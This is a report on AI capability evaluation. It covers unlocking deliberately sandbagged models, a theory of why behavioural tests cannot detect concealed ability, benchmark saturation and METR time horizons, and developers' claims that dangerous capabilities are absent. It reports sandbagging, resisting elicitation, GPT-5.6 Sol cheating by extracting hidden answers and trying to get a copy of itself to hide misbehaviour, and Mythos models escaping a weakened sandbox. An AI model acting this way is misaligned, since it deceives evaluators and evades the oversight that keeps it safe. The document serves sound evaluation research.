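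Le and colleagues made this edit at five layers in each of 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores, about the same as fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means the edited model slightly beat its honest score.) The edit also recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on two of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. On programming tasks, it worked for three models specialised in code but recovered only 39% of the gap for a general one.

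A companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), explains when a single edit is enough. It reports that the early layers of a locked model carry a signal to underperform, which a later layer uses to select an answer. Later layers can restore the signal if the edit comes too early, and the model has already selected a wrong answer if it comes too late. An edit at one well-chosen layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%.

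Both studies found that grafting fails on circuit-broken models, in which many layers disturb the internal values at once. Tan and colleagues recovered a median of about 2% in these models with a single edit. They fully unlocked the models by inserting the stored internal values that the password produces, but that is mathematically the same as putting the password in the prompt.

Wrong passwords unlocked the password-locked models just as well as the right one, whether they ended in a different number or used an unrelated word in the same format. The worst-case theorems describe a lock that opens for only one code, so these trained locks were much easier to open. An evaluator who guessed the general form of the password could have unlocked the models.

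In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the outputs of different attention heads vary together from question to question, and sorted the heads into groups that work closely together. In all four models they tested, the connections within these groups weakened on average when the model sandbagged. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. Llama-3.3-70B, told to underperform and given five worked examples in the prompt, scored 20% on MMLU, a suite of general-knowledge questions. With the selected heads also switched off, it scored 47%.

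In a stronger version, the researchers train small adjustments to those heads and leave the rest of the model alone. They compared it with other methods on four models from *The Elicitation Game*, all versions of Mistral:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
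| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method was best on all four models. Ordinary fine-tuning, which had easily unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' models, did worst of these four methods on both password-locked models. Putting five examples in the prompt beat it by about 30 points on the base model and 34 on the instruct model. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both models. These results support trying several methods and taking the best score.

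### Whether real sandbagging would be as easy to undo

Grafting needs an honest run to copy from, and the researchers usually got one by supplying the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough, and they didn't have to be about the dangerous subject. A direction found with school science questions also recovered performance on hazardous biology questions. But a direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered nothing in a model trained to underperform. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap on dangerous questions. An evaluator would be in roughly this position with a model that never behaves honestly on the subject.

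The locks may also be unusually easy to open because of how researchers make them. A password lock is a simple rule, usually added late in training, and the model has just practised the strong behaviour that the lock hides. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. An ability that a model learned in ordinary training and suppresses for more complicated reasons might be even harder to unlock.

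Sandbagging that nobody planned could be easier to notice in other ways. A model that has to work out when and how to underperform may do so in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. But Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without this reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to catch than theirs.

Le and colleagues created a more natural case by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers during evaluations, with no password. Grafting still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap when the model answered with a single letter, but three of four attempts failed when the model wrote freely. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works on sandbagging that arose by itself.

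### Mahran's partition theory

These experiments leave open whether a better behavioural test could always settle the matter. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that it could not always do so, because an evaluator can judge a model only by differences the evaluator can perceive. Mahran sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members an agent cannot tell apart, and calls this sorting the agent's partition. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

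In Mahran's small example, each input is a worked solution with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish only ten kinds of solution. It sends a solution to a model, which passes if it returns any solution with the same final answer.

Suppose three models, Ann, Bob and Cal, are given solutions to read. Ann reads both the reasoning and the final answer, Bob reads only the answer, and Cal reads only the answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. For any solution they receive, Ann and Bob return a valid solution with the same final answer as the one received. Their replies are identical on all 20 inputs, so the evaluator can't discover that Ann also reads the reasoning. Cal must give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 as to one ending in 8, so it gets at least one of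 them wrong.

Passing every test shows that a model can make at least the distinctions its evaluator makes. It doesn't set an upper limit, because a model that can make many more could appear to be the evaluator's equal. If a model fails a test, we can conclude that it lacks the ability to make a distinction only if it was trying to pass.

A sharper evaluator helps only if the model cooperates. If a second judge checks the reasoning, Ann can prove that she reads it by returning flawed solutions for flawed inputs. If she keeps returning valid solutions, she fails on all ten flawed inputs, as Bob does. Mahran proves more generally that a model at least as sharp as some weaker agent could, in principle, give exactly that agent's replies, and that no evaluator who sees only behaviour could then tell the two apart.

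The theory also predicts that if the first evaluator treated failure as a sign of sandbagging, it would wrongly accuse Cal, who is honestly weak, and never accuse Ann, even if she is hiding what she can see. The blue team made a similar mistake when it cleared Cedar and suspected all three honest models, although it wasn't using Mahran's test.

### How much the theory assumes

Mahran's proof assumes that a model can give any reply to what it perceives. To pass as a weaker model, a real model would have to work out how the weaker one would answer every question, including its particular mistakes, and Mahran accepts that this is a separate ability. The locked models in *The Elicitation Game* did this imperfectly, since some prompts elicited answers the weaker model would not have given.

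Telling inputs apart is also much easier than doing anything useful with them. A language model that can copy its prompt word for word can tell any two inputs apart, so it passes Mahran's test without understanding either of them. A lower bound on what such a model can distinguish is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can solve a physics problem. Mahran acknowledges this and limits the theorems to discrimination between inputs, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence.

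The guarantee that Cal gets caught has further conditions. The evaluator must try both members of a pair that Cal confuses, and a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. The model must also have no memory between tests, which excludes many AI agents. Random replies are a smaller problem. A model that can't separate two inputs passes on both with probability at most 1/4, because the inputs require different replies and its probabilities of giving those replies add up to at most 1. If the evaluator repeats each input m times, the probability of passing every time is at most (1/4)^m, or under one in a thousand when m = 5.

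Most of these objections don't affect the conclusion about concealment. If a model fails in exactly the way a weaker one would, an evaluator can't tell the two apart from their answers. The theorem doesn't establish how likely any real model is to do this. But anyone making a safety case from behaviour alone has to assume that the model didn't withhold ability, and should defend that assumption openly.

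### Whether training escapes the conclusion

Mahran's theorem covers a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which under the theory produces a different agent that may no longer imitate the weaker agent. The theorem is therefore consistent with the auditing game, in which one demonstration restored Cedar's performance.

Adding random noise to the weights also changes the model, but requires neither demonstrations nor an honest run. Mahran reports that in earlier work it significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and suite when the model was instructed to underperform. Le and colleagues found that it recovered at most 3% of the gap in their trained locks. Taylor and colleagues' version raised Cedar's and Oak's scores by an average of 9% on tasks where they were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't. That difference is too small to rely on.

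When training raises a score, it may have uncovered an ability or taught one. One worked physics problem can't teach a model graduate physics, so a large gain across hundreds of different questions after training on one is strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge. But one game of tic-tac-toe against a predictable opponent can teach a model to win, so winning after that training doesn't show that the model already could. Training a weaker model that isn't withholding ability on the same demonstration gives a rough measure of how much the demonstration teaches. Whether training uncovered or taught the ability hardly matters to someone worried about attackers who can fine-tune the model themselves.

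When training doesn't raise the score, Mahran's problem returns, because the trained model is again a fixed model with a low score. It may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. In *The Elicitation Game*, much of the models' ability stayed hidden after ordinary fine-tuning, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models built for research that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. So training can raise the lower bound on a model's ability, but it supports an upper bound only if the evaluator has reason to think the same training would have worked on a sandbagging model.

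Evaluators can test whether their method reveals hidden abilities by training copies of the model to hide an ability in several ways, then counting how many regain it. Suppose they initially see a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and their retraining restores the hidden ability in 85% of the altered copies. If the same retraining leaves the real model's score unchanged, that probability should fall to about 1.6%, since 0.1 × 0.15 / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9) ≈ 0.016. This calculation assumes that real sandbagging is as easy to undo as the artificial kind, and that retraining would never raise an honest model's score. If the method would work on only 30% of real cases, the probability falls only to about 7%, and no experiment so far can establish which success rate to use.

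## Claims of absence when models pass most of the tests

Retraining a model to look for withheld ability makes sense only after a low score. In early 2026, low scores started to become scarce because the newest models passed most of the tests that developers had built to show what models couldn't do. This makes it harder to set an upper bound on a model's abilities, even if no model sandbags.

Developers have often used what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These are proxy tasks with a threshold score, and a model that scores below the threshold presumably lacks the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a suite of scaled-down projects from the work of the company's own researchers. A model that couldn't do most of them would not meet expectations as an entry-level researcher.

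A high score on the suite doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, which involves much more than the suite covers. Once models pass most of the tests, their scores are no longer evidence that they lack the dangerous capability, but they aren't good evidence that they have it either. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer limits estimates of their ability.

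### METR's time horizon

The evaluator METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take an expert two hours.

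METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its horizon and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

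Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that METR needs both easy tasks that a model can solve and hard ones that it can't, so as to bracket its ability from both sides. A simplified calculation shows what happens when the hard ones run out. Suppose the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Then

horizon = task length × odds of success at that length.

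Suppose also that the suite's ten longest tasks take 16 hours each. If a model solves five, its success rate is 50% and the best estimate of its horizon is 16 hours. With only ten tasks, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which puts the horizon between about 4 and 70 hours. If the model solves nine, the best estimate is 144 hours and the range is from 20 hours to more than 6,000. If it solves all ten, the range has no upper limit.

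METR's actual calculation uses the whole suite and estimates how steeply success falls with task length, but it has the same weakness. Version 1.1 of the suite, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, and the other times were estimates.

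The improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved more than 80% of the tasks in the expanded suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% upper bound of 60 hours. (Understanding AI gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours, and the difference may be due to a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March.) In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

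An upper bound of 60 hours means that the suite had too few hard tasks to rule out that the model could do 60-hour tasks, not that METR thought it probably could. Other evidence made a long horizon believable for some kinds of work. On MirrorCode, a suite in which models rebuild existing programs, Opus 4.6 recreated a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes the suite's developers as believing that this would take a human engineer weeks.

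With so few hard tasks left, the treatment of a handful of runs can decide the result. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
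|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The usual rule is sensible for deciding whether a model did what it was asked, but it is a poor basis for an upper bound, because a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out.

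Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of 37 benchmarks for models that answer without a chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve fitted its results less well than before.

### The cost of harder tasks

Evaluators can write longer tasks, but someone has to do them first. If METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and wanted two human completion times for each, it would need 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, or 80 working weeks for one person. One estimate puts the cost at more than $1 million, not counting writing the tasks. That is over $310 an hour, which seems high for wages alone, but METR averages only successful attempts, so it also has to pay for failed ones. By comparison, GPQA cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics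 in 2024.

A million dollars is a small sum for a leading AI company, but time is a more serious constraint, because models may pass the new tasks before anyone has finished checking them. Very long tasks are also hard to design. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

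Evaluators could also get more out of a suite by looking for the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, called its 99% horizon, since a model that solves half of all 12-hour tasks may still fail at a few short ones. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The figure fits the rule of three, since 300 tasks without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. The suite would also need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be broken or unfair. If 2% were, no model could score above 98%, and every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

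A ceiling on reliability would also address only some dangers. It might be reassuring about a model that has to sabotage its developer's work for months without one visible mistake, but it offers little reassurance about a hacker, who needs an attack to work only once.

### How Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold for automating AI research is a model that could fully replace a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. For its February 2026 decision, Anthropic could no longer rule this out with the tests it had used for earlier models, so it asked 16 of its staff whether the new model met the threshold, and they said no. This summary matches the system card in outline but leaves out some complications.

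These are some of the automated results:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 427 times faster at best |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Get better results from a weaker model on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best |
| Do scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or lower | 5.86 at best |
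| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |

The model failed to match an expert's forecasting program, but a competent junior researcher could presumably fail at that too, so the failure doesn't rule out much. Anthropic judged that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably drop them.

Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, just over the threshold, and Anthropic had included a staff survey in that model's card. With Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence.

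The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own field, given three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those last five. According to the card, each either had used an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as zero out of 16.

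METR later examined the survey in an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, with access to the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. Anthropic had inferred it because the person "was clearly answering something different".

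The survey's wording was a bigger problem. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have chosen it while privately putting the chance at an alarming 40%. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but people may change a worrying answer in conversation more readily than a reassuring one.

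METR also thought the survey focused on the wrong danger. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while people still chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without it replacing a whole researcher.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of science, rather than on the survey. Evidence from public use is helpful but isn't available on the day of release.

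The card's data on Anthropic engineers' work seems to be better evidence than the survey. It includes a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. However, the record in the low-level coding task came from an experimental scaffold, and the standard one reached only 190 times, so some of the failures on real work might also disappear with better software around the model.

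Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" and prepared the kind of sabotage risk report its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Preparing the report was probably the most defensible part of the decision, because it made the decision depend less on the ceiling being right. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was correct to release the model but that its process was breaking down.

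### What developers still say is absent

In 2025 OpenAI claimed that o3 and o4-mini fell short of its High threshold in all three areas it tracked. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI claims this of the GPT-5.6 models only for AI self-improvement, and treats them all as High in cybersecurity and biology. It has since placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. A model qualifies for Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

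METR's support for the remaining claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is limited. METR had access to a "railfree" version of the model, its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's guide to setting up its coding software. But it concluded only that the model did not reach Critical in self-improvement, while OpenAI had claimed that it did not reach the lower High threshold. Because the time-horizon figures were so unreliable, METR based its conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

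Anthropic has partly replaced setting a new upper limit on each model's capabilities with comparing the model to earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison avoids having to find the new model's limit, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. A model that is no better overall could also still be better at something dangerous.

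Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still claimed that the models fell short of CB-2, the company's second threshold for biology. It also claimed that they were well below human researchers, and so rated the risk from automated AI research as low.

Their successors came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence on biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic asked teams to work on demanding scenarios with the model's help, and 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without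 it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

The case for absence rests on the poor quality of the results. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited barely relevant papers or overestimated how new an idea was. Mowshowitz accepts that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model is to CB-2.

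Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's other conclusion, that the model doesn't trigger its threshold for automated research, citing METR's November estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. METR had raised this possibility in its review of the Opus 4.6 survey. Anthropic may be right that the model couldn't replace its researchers but wrong that it would have to replace them to be dangerous.

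The public models may not be the ones that matter most for this risk. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores from Anthropic's August risk report on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. A ceiling for the models on sale does not limit what a developer can do with a stronger one it keeps for itself.

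In cybersecurity, Anthropic has largely stopped relying on claims that its models lack dangerous abilities. By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws. Fable 5.2 has the same ability, so Anthropic uses software filters to block risky requests and makes organisations apply for access to Mythos.

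### Models that recognise tests

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes it harder to predict what the two models will do in real use.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may have learned to respect the limits or to recognise this sort of test, and the percentages fit both explanations. They measure what the models chose to do, so they are not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less able to escape.

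Anthropic therefore also monitors models during training, reviews transcripts of its staff using them, uses outside testers and studies the models' internals. With Opus 4.6, it tried suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, then repeated several evaluations, including one of biology knowledge. A higher score with those patterns suppressed would point to withheld ability. Suppressing the patterns is more useful than counting how often a model mentions being tested, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

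METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such conduct was easy to catch. It would worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model is better behaved or just better at avoiding detection, and traditional testing before release doesn't give them that access.

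Models can also affect their own tests when developers use them to work on the evaluation software. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating the model. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials compare what people achieve with a model's help and without it. They are closer than benchmarks to what developers need to know about misuse, because they include the user's skill, mistakes and persistence. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. One group had the model and the other had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but expert graders did not broadly agree that any single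 plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

In another trial, specialists wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8, so the model seemed to have a comfortable margin. In earlier rounds, however, the threshold was 4.5. Anthropic lowered it after further analysis and advice from experts, because even a few errors can ruin such work in a real laboratory. The lower threshold may well be right, but it more than doubled the model's apparent margin, from 2.1 errors to 4.8.

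The trials are also hard to compare. Users of Opus 4 had two days, those with Opus 4.5 had four, and those with Opus 4.6 had three. The Opus 4.5 group made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps only because of the extra day. Small groups make such comparisons noisier. A study large enough to fix this can take months, and by then the developer may have a better model.

### Asking experts

A survey takes days rather than months, and its respondents can consider things no test covers. Anthropic's staff noticed that Opus 4.6 had poor judgement about simple solutions and struggled to revise its plans. But their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and METR's earlier research found that people judge such gains badly.

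METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely (less than 1%)". Even if all 16 respondents had clearly said no from the start, up to 17% of similar staff could disagree, by the calculation used for repeated test failures. More respondents would narrow that range, but they could still all be wrong in the same way about what the model might do with better software.

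Outside forecasters have less reason to favour the company, but they often lack the information that staff have. Asking both groups the same question and publishing both sets of answers would at least show how far the groups differ.

### Unsolved problems as tests

The answer to an unsolved problem can't be in the training data, and a set of such problems is much harder to saturate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes, one by completing a calculation that physicists had found too laborious to finish in 2003. Searching for unknown software flaws is similar. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, after a year in which each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

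Unsolved problems, such as finding unknown flaws in a program or proving an open conjecture, are excellent tests for showing what a model can do but much worse for showing what it can't. A model that finds no flaws may have been given a program with none left, and one that fails to prove a conjecture has done no worse than every human who tried. Each problem can also be used only once, because its solution may enter the next model's training data. Evaluators can still rank models fairly by giving them the same new problems at the same time. Mathematics may also be a misleading guide to other work, since a computer can check a proof but not whether someone is managing a laboratory well.

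Ordinary work that needs doing anyway might be a better source of upper bounds. If a company tries a model on a real project and the model fails in a way that a junior employee would not, the failure is at least relevant to the job. Someone still has to show that the model would have failed even with better elicitation.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision is a good example of what outsiders can add. Anthropic had published the survey's main result, but only someone with the underlying material could find out that one of the 16 answers had been inferred. Anthropic was expected to correct its report as a result.

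Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A right of veto matters even when a company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether other reviews were blocked.

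Delay is also a problem. METR began the Opus 4.6 review on March 6, a month after the model's release, and delivered its final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Earlier and continuing access would help with the delay, but it would not give METR a new way to prove that an ability is absent, because an evaluator inside the company faces the same saturated tests as the staff.

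### The forecast for mid-2027

In early 2026, some evaluators expected that if progress kept its pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models. Much of this has already happened. By February, Anthropic's automated research tests no longer ruled out its higher threshold. Its hacking tests were saturated, and its current claim about biology depends heavily on work by people using the model.

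The forecast is about benchmarks that already exist, so the usual reply, that people can pay to build harder ones, doesn't refute it. A company that spends heavily on training can afford a few million dollars for tests. But to support claims of absence, new benchmarks would have to be built faster than models learn to pass them, and each would need its own argument that a model that fails it lacks the dangerous ability.

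A benchmark can also stop ruling out an ability because the model has it. OpenAI, for example, classified GPT-6 Astra as meeting its Critical standard for hacking. Even a better test should not have shown that such a model's hacking ability was safely limited. Harder tests would help in AI research and biology, where developers still claim that models lack some abilities, but only while those claims are true.
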